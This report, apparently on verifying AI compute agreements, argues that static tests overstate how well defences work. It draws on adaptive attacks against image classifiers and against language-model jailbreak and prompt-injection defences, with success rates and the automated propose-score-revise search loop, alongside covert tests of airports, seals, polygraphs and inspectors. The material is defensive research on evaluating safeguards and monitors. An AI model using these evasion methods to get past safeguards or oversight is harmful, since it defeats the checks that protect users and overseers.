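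Other defences were only partly defeated. Tramèr and colleagues had expected one detection scheme to resist their attacks, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of attacked images handled correctly fell from 30% to 11% for one form of the scheme, and from 55% to 37% for another. The earlier figures had also come from adaptive tests. An adaptive test therefore gives only an upper limit on the worst-case detection probability, and that limit can be well above the true value if the designers run the test themselves.

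### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to static tests. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve recent defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks. Others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as an email or web page, to make the model do something the user never asked for. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues reached success rates above 90% against most of the twelve defences.

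In their main automated attack, a language model writes candidate texts, a program tries each one on the defended system, and a second model scores how close it came to succeeding. The first model then gets a selection of past attempts to improve on, with up to 800 tries per scenario. In a second method, the researchers retrained the attacking model on its results as it went along. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated scoring can count worthless attempts as successes.

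Three of the defences add to or rearrange the model's instructions. Against two of these, fixed attacks on a standard set of office tasks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against the third, an instruction optimised to prevent jailbreaks, 96% of attacks by one method and 98% by another succeeded. Three more defences train the model on collections of attacks. One had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the search raised to 96%, and the other two failed in every case.

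The defences most like a verification layer are the detectors. Four of the twelve are separate programs that screen text for signs of an attack. A fifth, MELON, runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model takes the same actions both times, the planted text is probably causing them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, Nasr and colleagues obtained these results:

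| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

(The attack figures for Protect AI leave out attacks that failed only because the detector mistook the data to be stolen for an attack.)

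PIGuard did best, but the model completed only about half as many of its users' tasks with it as with no detector, which is another form of the false-alarm problem. Some detectors gave modest protection, but Nasr and colleagues doubt they would still do so if developers tuned them to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Attack success in this table is not one minus the detection rate, because an attack also fails if the model reads the planted text and ignores it. This difference matters for static tests. The fixed attack never succeeded against another model, GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so any detector added to that model would have received a perfect static score. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini both with and without PromptGuard, so PromptGuard had apparently contributed nothing. GPT-5 Mini with other defences resisted attack better than most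 combinations, with attack success rates between 47% and 81%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would raise these figures, which is plausible but not yet shown.

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, gives a model a secret word to repeat and raises an alarm if the text under inspection stops the model from repeating it. Its designers had trained it against an adaptive attacker and reported almost no misses. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time. They also report that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks.

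### What knowledge and persistence are worth

The MELON tests give a rare measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing the design. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search, which tries texts and revises them, succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON works and 95% of the time with full details of the design.

Trying and revising therefore added 53 percentage points, and knowing the design added another 19. If that split were typical, a verifier would gain more from denying the cheater feedback than from hiding the design. But these figures come from one defence on one model, and the split might differ for an attacker who learned the design first and then had only a few tries.

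Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote texts to plant and could watch the model's actions, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the search effectively had one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of them, and the search outperformed the other two. But a state that wanted to evade a verification layer could also assign many people to the task, and it would need only one of them to succeed.

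Most individual submissions failed. In the competition's MELON scenario, between 0.0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the underlying model. People did beat this defence, but it stopped at least 97% of their attempts. The few successes matter more when attackers can fail without consequence, while the high failure rate matters more when each failed attempt might prompt an inspection.

### Smaller gaps

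*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026) found a much smaller gap. It tested seven existing defences, most of which Nasr and colleagues had also attacked. For each defence, it compared the most successful of several fixed attacks with the most successful of six adaptive ones. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

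The gap is smaller here partly because taking the best of several fixed attacks makes the static test harder. The adaptive attackers may also have been weaker. At least one of the six used a model with only four billion parameters to write its attacks, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 that they had picked because the undefended model already failed them. On a matched set of cases, the gap might have been even smaller.

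The same researchers also built a defence that trains the model to reason about whether its next action serves the user's request. Each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates for the two models were 2.9% and 3.8%. These results are good, but they come from the defence's own designers, as did the original results for nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues later beat.

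In tests of more recent frontier models, the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks looks small in percentage points but large as a ratio. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. A search that revised its prompts based on the model's answers succeeded for 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

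The rates rose by only eight and five percentage points, but those are roughly fiftyfold and more than hundredfold increases. The units differ somewhat, since one run of the search can involve many prompts. Even so, a developer who planned for two successes per thousand would badly underestimate an attacker who gets 85. Deployed products may do better, because the tests did not include the extra filters that companies add.

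On the newer Fable 5.1, the adaptive search succeeded for 8.8% of requests, only slightly more than the 7.6% for a single persuasive rewording with no feedback from the model. A static test that included such rewordings would have found most of the weakness, but one that used only the old templates might have missed it.

### Defences that kept part of their strength

Adversarial training has the best long-term record among the image defences. At each step of training, the developers attack the current version of the classifier and then train it to label the altered images correctly. They optimise the attack afresh each time, so the classifier is trained on something close to the worst case instead of a fixed list of old attacks. The classifier that beat thermometer encoding by 47% to 30% was trained this way. Athalye and colleagues could not refute its designers' claims, because the designers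 had already tested it with a strong attack.

Later versions have improved on this. RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust image classifiers, lists a 2019 model that classifies 59.5% of attacked images correctly. The current leader on CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page reaches 71.1%, and the next two reach 70.7% and 66.1%. All these figures are for small colour photographs in which the attacker may change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% of unaltered photographs right but can fall to zero under such an attack. Adversarial training is therefore a success, but the best classifier on the list still gets almost three in ten attacked images wrong.

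Even 71% is an upper limit, because RobustBench uses AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks, which nobody tailors to each new entry. Tramèr and colleagues compared AutoAttack's results with their own on four defences and found that AutoAttack only partly beat two that they had broken completely. The protection also depends on the kind of change used in training. A classifier trained against small changes to every pixel may do poorly when the attacker changes the image in some other way. A verifier who trained a monitor on known ways of hiding a workload could expect similar trouble with new ones.

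In a "plan-then-execute" defence, a language model decides on its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted material, so planted text cannot add an action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues did not test such systems because most of the attacks in their scenarios were bound to fail against them. However, these systems can do fewer kinds of task, since a model often needs to read something before it can decide what to do next.

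### How far the record generalises

Researchers choosing to attack the defences they expect to break doesn't look like a serious problem in the image studies. Carlini and Wagner tested the earliest proposals, Athalye and colleagues tested nearly every eligible defence from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had selected, whatever the result. Nasr and colleagues chose defences to cover a range of techniques, which leaves more room for judgement.

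The exclusions matter more. Athalye and colleagues omitted defences with mathematical proofs, and Nasr and colleagues omitted the plan-then-execute systems. The remaining defences mostly try to recognise or blunt an attack, with no guarantee of success. A monitor that classifies a chip's activity from its power draw is a defence of this kind, so the record is a reasonable guide to how it might fare, though a poorer guide to a layer whose security rests on a proof or on the structure of the system.

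These studies do not provide an average fall in detection that can be applied to a new layer of defence. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable across defences, because they followed each designer's choice of tasks and measures. The image studies report a mix of detection rates, accuracy and distortion. The evidence supports only the looser conclusion that a high score on static tests is a poor guide to performance against adaptive attacks. In the Gemini tests, MELON stopped every fixed attack and Protect AI let through 15%, yet the adaptive search succeeded about 90% of the time against both.

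The hardest question is how much of the fall in detection rates depends on attackers being able to retry digital inputs freely. One of the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random variations of an image at each of 100 steps, or two million calculations per image. In Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the typical successful search needed between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the defence and model. An operator trying to hide a training run has to occupy real chips for every try, even when practising in private, so they would probably explore far fewer strategies.

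A cheating data centre operator has an advantage over an image attacker, because the operator can rearrange the entire workload as long as the training remains worth doing, while the image attacker may make only changes too small for people to notice.

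## What covert tests of airports, seals, lie detectors and inspectors show

A machine-learning attacker can usually fail hundreds of times at no risk, but someone who smuggles a weapon or lies to an inspector can't. Tests of physical security therefore help to show whether detection still falls when attempts are few and each failure is risky. These tests can overstate detection for three reasons: the guards may recognise the testers, the rules may forbid methods that a real cheater would try, or testers who are free to try anything may not know where the defence is weak. The last two matter because an adaptive cheater would choose a method that the testers did not. Recognition makes the measured detection rate too high even for a clumsy cheater who has never studied the defence.

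### Airport screeners who recognised the testers

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees screening at about 440 US airports. In its covert tests, testers try to get mock weapons and explosives past the screeners. In 2008 the agency had just redesigned the tests that staff at each airport ran. In *Transportation Security* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, expected the new programme to measure screening performance if TSA carried it out well.

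In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to run the same type of covert test that local staff had been running, at 40 airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that, according to TSA officials, screeners did worse against the contractor's testers than they had against local staff. The officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. The size of the difference is secret. Cleverer smuggling is an unlikely explanation, since the type of test was the same. The officials suspected that screeners had known when local staff were testing them, partly because some airports had scored so much better than others on the same tests. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers the screeners would not know. One small airport used new hires, members of the National Guard and FBI staff. Zenko adds in *How Not to Red Team* that testers may look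 or behave like government employees while they queue, or may tip off friends among the screeners.

The local tests came first, but a later comparison makes it unlikely that the screeners got worse in between. TSA had begun sending testers from headquarters to run the same scenarios as airport staff, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the two groups over three six-month periods, using more than 15,000 tests. At passenger checkpoints, the headquarters testers found a lower detection rate in every period, by more than the margin TSA allowed. For checked baggage, the difference stayed within the margin. GAO does not explain the contrast, but screeners of checked bags don't normally see the person who handed the bag in, which fits the idea that checkpoint screeners recognized the testers from their own airport.

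GAO's auditors also found ways that screeners could recognize a test. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener told them that staff often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. Recognition may not explain the whole gap, though. About 80 local teams built their own test items, and some of these may have been easier to find. TSA sent the local detection rates to the White House budget office each quarter as a measure of its performance.

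Defense Daily describes a more direct warning, a message on a TSA network that gave staff details of covert testers, including that they travelled as a couple. A senior official tried to recall it within 14 minutes. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, concluded in March 2009 that the message had compromised the tests.

The screeners had adapted to the test, so an ordinary smuggler who knew nothing about the system would have been less likely to be caught than the local figures suggested. These results are therefore not evidence about adaptive cheaters.

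### Sixty-seven out of seventy

The best-known airport result came from different testers, staff of the inspector general, who in 2015 got mock weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Zenko recounts that the figure leaked to ABC News. In one case, according to TIME, an alarm sounded but the officer who then searched the tester missed the fake explosive. Three detections in 70 attempts is a rate of 4%. If the attempts were independent, sampling error alone would allow a true rate of about 1% to 12%.

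The inspector general, John Roth, told a Senate hearing that the testers, whom TIME called "Red Teams", were auditors with no specialised background in getting round security (The Washington Times, 2015). Officials had implied that they had special training. Roth later told a House committee that the tests covered eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results at all of them, and that technology, procedures and people had all failed (*TSA*, 2015).

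The testers' lack of skill suggests that the 4% detection rate does not show the effect of replacing a routine tester with a skilled opponent. Their test was closer to what Carlini and Wagner call a zero-knowledge attack, although the inspector general's office had run covert tests at airports for years, and that experience may have guided the auditors' choice of items. A better-informed attack could hardly have lowered the rate much further. There is also no public figure from an easier test of the same checkpoints, so the result cannot be used to measure the gap between static and adaptive testing.

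Defense Daily reported that Roth told another committee the results had not surprised TSA, because its own covert tests had produced similar ones. Presumably he meant the agency's national tests, not the local ones with the inflated pass rates. If so, TSA had two sets of results for the same checkpoints, and the set with the lower pass rates was more accurate.

The problem persisted after the retraining. In 2017 the inspector general reported that tests at 20 airports had again found failures of people, equipment and procedures, according to the *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019). After a more recent round of classified tests, investigators questioned whether scanners could detect threats in footwear well enough to support a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Would-be smugglers could learn of the change from the news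 and adapt to it, and a detection rate measured beforehand would be out of date for those who did.

### Radiation monitors that rehearsed

A defence can also recognise a test by its materials. In 2007 the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, another part of the Department of Homeland Security, was testing new radiation monitors for ports and border crossings, for a purchase of about $1.2 billion. The monitors scan passing trucks and have to tell dangerous radioactive material from harmless cargo that is slightly radioactive, such as ceramics. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2007) called the test methods biased because the office had made practice runs with almost all of the test materials, and had let the manufacturers collect the data and adjust their monitors before the formal tests.

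Some adjustment is normal for any instrument, but a real smuggler's cargo is not available for calibration, so this is the same error as tuning a detector on the violations that will later test it. GAO also objected that the office had not used enough of the materials that can mask a dangerous source, and had not tried to find the limits of what the monitors could detect. This restricted the testers' methods and left a gap that an adaptive smuggler would look for. Neither criticism establishes how often the monitors would have missed a real smuggler, because nobody had run a test to measure that.

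### Seals and informed testers

Tests of tamper-indicating seals come closer to adaptive tests. A seal is meant to show an inspector that somebody has opened a container, not to keep people out, so an attacker defeats it by opening the container without leaving a sign that the inspector will notice. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals between visits. Inspectors of AI chips probably would too, since they could put little trust in a sensor's readings if the operator could open its case unnoticed.

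Roger Johnston led teams at two US national laboratories, Los Alamos and later Argonne, that studied how to defeat seals. *Vulnerability Assessment of Security Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 1997) covered 94 commercial and government designs, some of them electronic. The team defeated them all with quick, cheap, low-tech methods. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) brought the total to 244 designs. One person working alone could defeat most of them within about two minutes each, and any of them within about half an hour.

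These testers knew which seal they would face, could take copies apart in a laboratory, and were free to use unusual methods. A state that hosts inspectors would have much the same advantages. The times exclude the work of devising the attack, so they understate the total effort, but they still show a verifier how long a cheater needs alone with the container.

A defeat time measures how long an attack takes, not how likely an inspector is to detect it, and how often attacks succeed in practice depends on how carefully the inspector examines the seal. Johnston's team thought that small changes to many of the seals, or to how people used and checked them, would greatly improve security. The results are therefore a strong reason not to trust a seal that has been tested only by ordinary handling, but a weaker reason not to use seals at all.

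### Lie detectors and interviews

An inspector who interviews staff might want to use a polygraph to help judge their answers. It records signs such as breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, found that polygraph tests about specific incidents could tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" among people untrained in beating them. Even without such training, the errors are a problem when violators are rare. The council worked through a hypothetical case of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a polygraph more accurate than it thought likely in practice. A threshold set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Raising the threshold until only about 40 innocent people failed would let eight of the ten spies pass.

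The council also worried about countermeasures, which are deliberate efforts by examinees to distort the readings. It expected the most dangerous people to have the strongest reasons, and the best help, to learn them. The clearest experimental evidence comes from Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*. They had 100 volunteers act out a crime and trained 80 of them in a mental or a physical countermeasure. With either type, about half of the trained volunteers beat the test, and the examiner had difficulty detecting the countermeasures. The experiment changed what the examinees knew but kept the examiners' methods the same, so it measures adaptation, which the airport comparison does not. However, the volunteers faced no serious penalty for failing, and the council had little evidence on how well countermeasures work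 for real suspects.

Anyone can buy a polygraph and hire an examiner, so an adversary can practice with the machine in a way they can't with the other side's interviewers. Adding a polygraph might therefore make an interview easier to prepare for.

Unaided human judgement also has a mixed record. TSA spent about $878 million between 2007 and 2012 on officers who watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. Roth told the House committee that GAO had analysed more than 400 studies and concluded that those signs might not identify dangerous people. He also described two cases in which officials' suspicions were correct. In 1999, a customs officer thought a driver was behaving oddly and ordered a search of the car, which contained explosives. In 2001, an immigration officer turned away a man who gave evasive answers. Investigators later found that he was to have joined the September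 11 hijackers. Two successes without a count of the failures are not enough to estimate a detection probability, but they are a reason not to treat interviews as worthless.

### Volkswagen's software

A covert test is hidden from the people under inspection, but Volkswagen's diesel cars defeated a test whose procedure was public. To approve a car for sale, US regulators had it driven on laboratory rollers through a fixed, published pattern of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software detected the test from readings such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had it, including about half a million in the United States.

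The laboratory instruments were accurate, but the violation stopped whenever they were running. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) exposed it by using portable instruments to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times.

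Even then, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much, but Volkswagen admitted to the software only after regulators refused to approve its models for the next year. The case doesn't show how common such cheating is, since people hear only about the schemes that are discovered.

### Fish vendors who learned the timetable

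Nearly all of the evidence so far lacks a comparison group, so it is hard to know how the same people would have behaved under a different kind of inspection. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) has one, because it reports a randomised trial run with the Chilean fisheries service, which enforces a ban on selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish breed.

Most Chileans who buy hake get it at open-air markets. Groups of vendors, called circuits, move between these markets on fixed days. The trial covered 106 circuits in September 2015. Inspectors visited 83 of them but not the other 23. In 39 of the inspected circuits they kept to a predictable schedule, such as the same days and time each week, and in 44 the researchers varied the day at random without changing the number of visits. Separately, inspectors visited 34 of the 83 circuits twice a week and the other 49 once.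 A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

To measure sales, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to ask for hake, even at stalls that had none on display. These shoppers made about 900 visits during the ban. Their visits gave a count of violations that did not depend on what the inspectors noticed, which verifiers of most agreements lack.

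| Type of inspection | Hake counted | Change in share of stalls selling, compared with no inspection | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schedules | Fresh and on display | −17.8 points | 8.2 |
| All schedules | Any form | −13.0 points | 8.9 |
| Predictable schedule | Any form | −6.0 points | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable schedule | Any form | −19.2 points | 9.4 |
| Two visits a week | Any form | −7.0 points | 9.5 |
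| One visit a week | Any form | −16.2 points | 9.0 |

(Sales fell in the uninspected markets as well, so these are additional falls. The first two rows leave out markets that also had a publicity campaign, and the other rows include them.)

Unpredictable inspections cut sales by about 13 percentage points more than predictable ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the schedule had no effect. The effect of predictable inspections was too small to distinguish from zero. Inspectors followed the same search procedures under both schedules, so the difference came from how vendors responded.

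Vendors responded partly by moving their sales. Those whom inspectors always visited at the same market on the same day of the week kept selling at their other markets. In the second half of the month, sales were another 9 percentage points lower among vendors who had met inspectors in several places and on different days. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within a circuit.

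Vendors also changed how they sold. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the stall and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen fish from August, before the ban. Frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were lenient about it. Many vendors admitted to the disguised shoppers that the fish was fresh. In the inspected circuits, 7.2% of vendors sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. In uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from any inspected one, no vendors did either. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were using one of the two methods, and after a fourth visit nearly all of them were.

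A regulator who counted only fish on open display would therefore have overestimated the effect of its inspections. Visible hake fell by 17.8 points, but when Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak included hidden and frozen fish, the fall was only 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

Inspecting vendors twice a week appeared to work less well than inspecting them once, but the difference could easily be chance. The researchers' explanation is that each visit makes the next one seem more likely but also teaches vendors what inspectors overlook. In their own simulation, frequent inspection does worse only for a while, then does better again. The result suggests that verifiers should consider how much information each inspection gives away, but it is too weak to show that they should inspect less.

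The publicity campaign, which asked consumers not to buy hake during the ban, cut sales by about 13 points whether or not the count included hidden and frozen fish. Where it ran without inspections, no vendor hid or froze anything. A vendor can hide fish from an inspector but has to let customers know about it to sell it.

### Stakes, people and few attempts

In these cases, cheaters lose something both by evading and by getting caught, which is mostly not true in the machine-learning record. Hidden fish attracts fewer buyers, and customers prefer fresh fish to frozen. Vendors accepted those lost sales when inspectors came, and less often at markets where inspectors had not been. This matches the earlier payoff calculation, and it suggests that a verifier can't assume cheaters will always use their best concealment, since they may save it for when they expect an inspection.

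Human inspectors have weaknesses that a classifier does not, because they recognise colleagues and make allowances for a plausible story. The Chilean inspectors could probably tell fresh fish from frozen. But vendors discovered how strictly the inspectors enforced the rule, which no test of their ability to tell the fish apart would have revealed.

The cases also suggest that a cheater can learn a lot from few attempts. Nearly all of the remaining hake sellers changed their methods within four visits, which is fewer tries than a typical successful search against a language-model defence needed. Sellers learned by watching the inspectors, and some probably learned from others, since 4% of vendors in uninspected markets near inspected ones were also hiding or freezing hake. Volkswagen needed no failed attempts, because the test procedure was public and it could practise on its own cars.

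Adaptation in the field was less complete than in most of the language-model tests. Unpredictable inspections in Chile still prevented a substantial share of sales after vendors had begun to adapt. The vendors were small traders with only a month to learn, and a state with years to prepare might adapt more fully.

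## How to run an adaptive test

The Chilean vendors needed about four visits to learn what inspectors would overlook. A verifier can find such gaps earlier by having testers act as the cheater before deploying the layer. Most of the method comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which has a checklist for testing image classifiers, and from later work by Tramèr and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues. All of this work concerns software, so I am extrapolating in the last column of this table, which adapts each step to a physical layer such as a power monitor.

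| Step | What testers and designers do | For a physical layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the threat model | State what the cheater knows, controls, wants and can spend | Include access to the equipment and how much delay the forbidden work can bear |
| 2. Freeze the layer | Fix every part and setting before the test | Fix the firmware, the alarm threshold and the inspectors' instructions too |
| 3. Hand over the full design | Give testers the documents, the code and a working copy | Supply spare units that testers may take apart |
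| 4. Find the part that matters | Work out which component detection depends on | Examine the sensor, the classifier and the human review separately |
| 5. Define success | Count only violations that truly go undetected | Require the hidden job to do useful work without an alarm or a follow-up visit |
| 6. Start simple | Try the most direct approach and study why it fails | Change how the job runs before building any equipment |
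| 7. Search widely | Use several automated methods, and people | Search on recordings or a copy, then confirm on real hardware |
| 8. Retest after every change | Design new attacks for the new version | Count a firmware update or a new chip model as a change |
| 9. Report detection against effort | Give the detection rate at each level of effort | Count staff-weeks, chip-hours and live trials |

### Before the search begins

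A threat model makes the designer's claim possible to disprove. Without one, the designer of a power monitor could dismiss every successful evasion as something no real cheater would do, and a tester could count cutting the monitor's cable as a successful evasion. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that testers stay within the designer's stated threat model. An evasion outside it is worth reporting, but it doesn't refute the claim.

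The same guide lets the defender withhold a secret that is easy to replace, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, provided that an attacker cannot work it out by observing the system. A fixed random number added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could work it out by comparing the outputs with what they should have been. By this standard, a verifier may withhold the date of the next inspection, but probably not an alarm threshold that an operator could infer from which jobs set off alarms.

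Freezing the layer should include freezing the scoring. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that choices in the evaluation process can alter a benchmark's results independently of the attacks. This makes it hard to tell whether one system resists attack better than another or was just measured differently.

Giving testers a working copy of the sensor saves a lot of effort. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences from the 2018 conference as testing them. Testers who have to reconstruct a sealed sensor from its manual could use up most of their budget before they try a single evasion.

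### A detector that survived its designers' test

The noise-adding detector that Tramèr and colleagues defeated completely illustrates steps 4 to 6. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) introduced this detector, which relies on the fragility of images produced by ordinary attacks. Adding random noise to such an image tended to shift the classifier's scores back towards the correct label, whereas the scores of untouched images showed no consistent drift.

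The detector measures that shift. For an image *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the score of the winning label and *b*(*x*) the score of some other label. The detector adds random noise *δ* many times and calculates

*T* = average of [*b*(*x* + *δ*) − *a*(*x* + *δ*)] + [*a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)].

It flags the image if *T* exceeds a threshold for any other label. The first bracket is the other label's lead with noise, and the last bracket is the winning label's lead without noise. The two nearly cancel in an untouched image, because the winner's lead is about the same with or without noise.

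Roth and colleagues reported 99% detection with fewer than 1% false alarms, and wrote that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector". Their adaptive test used an attack that averaged over random noise, so that the altered image would keep its wrong label when the detector added noise. In the set-up that Tramèr and colleagues later examined, the claimed detection rate was 71.4%.

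Tramèr and colleagues looked at the two parts of *T* separately and found that averaging over the noise in that attack had reduced the first part by making the wrong label more stable. But the attack still pushed the classifier's confidence in that label as high as it could, so the second part stayed abnormally large. Attacks that make the smallest possible change have the opposite problem. They leave confidence low, but the image is so close to the boundary between two labels that noise pushes it back across.

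In the new test, Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked an untouched image with a different label and altered the target image until its scores matched those of the other image. This gave the wrong label an ordinary amount of confidence and accounted for most of the fall in detection. When they also averaged the matching over the noise, detection fell to zero and every image still fooled the classifier.

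Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently arrived at a very similar attack. They compared it with an ordinary attack and with the kind the designers had used, at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Noise added by the detector | Ordinary attack detected | Noise-tolerant attack detected | Score-matching attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
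| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

(Pixel values run from −1 to 1.)

With noise of 0.1 and a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, the noise-tolerant attack cut detection from 96.6% to 3.6%. A tester who tried only the heaviest noise would have missed this clear warning and might have thought the detector fairly sound.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the detector by training a new one on images from the score-matching attack, and it caught 62.7% of them. They then designed an attack on the new detector, and it caught only 1.7%. Finally, they trained a detector through repeated rounds of attack and retraining. When they attacked the finished version, it caught 2.9%. Step 8 calls for new attacks after each change because a designer who had stopped after the first repair could have reported 62.7% in good faith.

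### Six themes

Tramèr and colleagues drew six themes from their thirteen cases, along with a general rule to keep attacks simple. In ordinary words:

- *Attack the whole defence at once if possible.* One defence randomly deleted parts of each image and reconstructed them. The designers' main attack did not average over the random deletions and left 35% of images correctly labelled. An attack that did so left 15%.
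- *Otherwise, find the parts that matter.* A complicated defence may depend on one or two components, and testers can then ignore the rest.
- *Choose a goal that is easy to pursue.* Imitating one particular innocent example, as in the score-matching attack, can be easier than trying to look innocent in general.
- *Make sure that a better score means a better evasion.* One defence had a separate detector for each label. Its designers' attack tried to satisfy the detectors for all the wrong labels, when only one of them would check the image.
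- *Try different search methods.* One defence made the classifier's scores jump about so much that the usual calculations were useless. Averaging over many nearby images got round this and reduced accuracy from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.
- *If the defence learns from attacks, train it on strong ones.* Several defences did worse when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training did alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

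The case of "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" shows why a simple attack helps. The detector accepted an image only if its label withstood random noise and the image was close enough to a decision boundary for a standard attack to change the label in a few steps. The designers' adaptive test pursued four goals at once without balancing them properly, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one goal had dominated the others. They instead made an altered image that the model misclassified with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. This reduced both accuracy and detection to 0% on small colour photographs. Testers can usually see why such a simple search fails, but a failed attack with four competing goals has many possible explanations.

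Tramèr and colleagues warn against using their attacks as templates. For any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

### Searching with programs and people

Once testers have a suitable goal, most of the remaining work is search. Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks on language models as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose some candidate evasions.
2. Score each by running it against the defence.
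3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method of proposing, using what the scores revealed, and begin again.

An adaptive test uses the same loop whether the candidate attacks come from calculations on the model's internals, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search, or people.

Scoring needs the most thought. If the score shows only success or failure, the search cannot build on near misses and becomes little better than guessing. The scoring model in Nasr and colleagues' search therefore rated each attempt from 1 to 10, and the proposing model also received the target's written output. Testers of Rahman and Tajdari's chip monitor should see its estimated probability of training after every trial, not just whether it raised an alarm. This would save many trials, and a cheater practising in private could get a similar signal.

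People should also take part, since the competitors in Nasr and colleagues' contest collectively beat the automated search. The shortest successful text in each scenario earned $200, and anyone could take the prize by finding a shorter one, which encouraged competitors to continue after their first success. A verifier could similarly pay for the evasion that takes the fewest resources instead of the first one found. Nasr and colleagues also recommend telling human testers about every defence in place.

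### Checking that the attack works

An attack can fail because the layer is good or because the testers have made a mistake. Much of the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* consists of ways to find such mistakes. If the attack is working properly:

- giving the cheater more freedom never makes evasion less successful, and unlimited freedom makes it succeed every time;
- an attack that improves in many steps does better than one that takes a single step;
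- testers with full knowledge do better than testers without it, and both do better than random trial and error;
- doubling the length of the search makes little difference to the result;
- the attack succeeds against a version with the protection removed, or one that somebody has deliberately broken;
- if the defence involves chance, the attack succeeds when the testers hold the random choices fixed.

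The first of these is easy to apply to a power monitor. A training job slowed almost to a standstill should escape notice. If the monitor still flags it, either the testers have made an error or the monitor is responding to something other than training.

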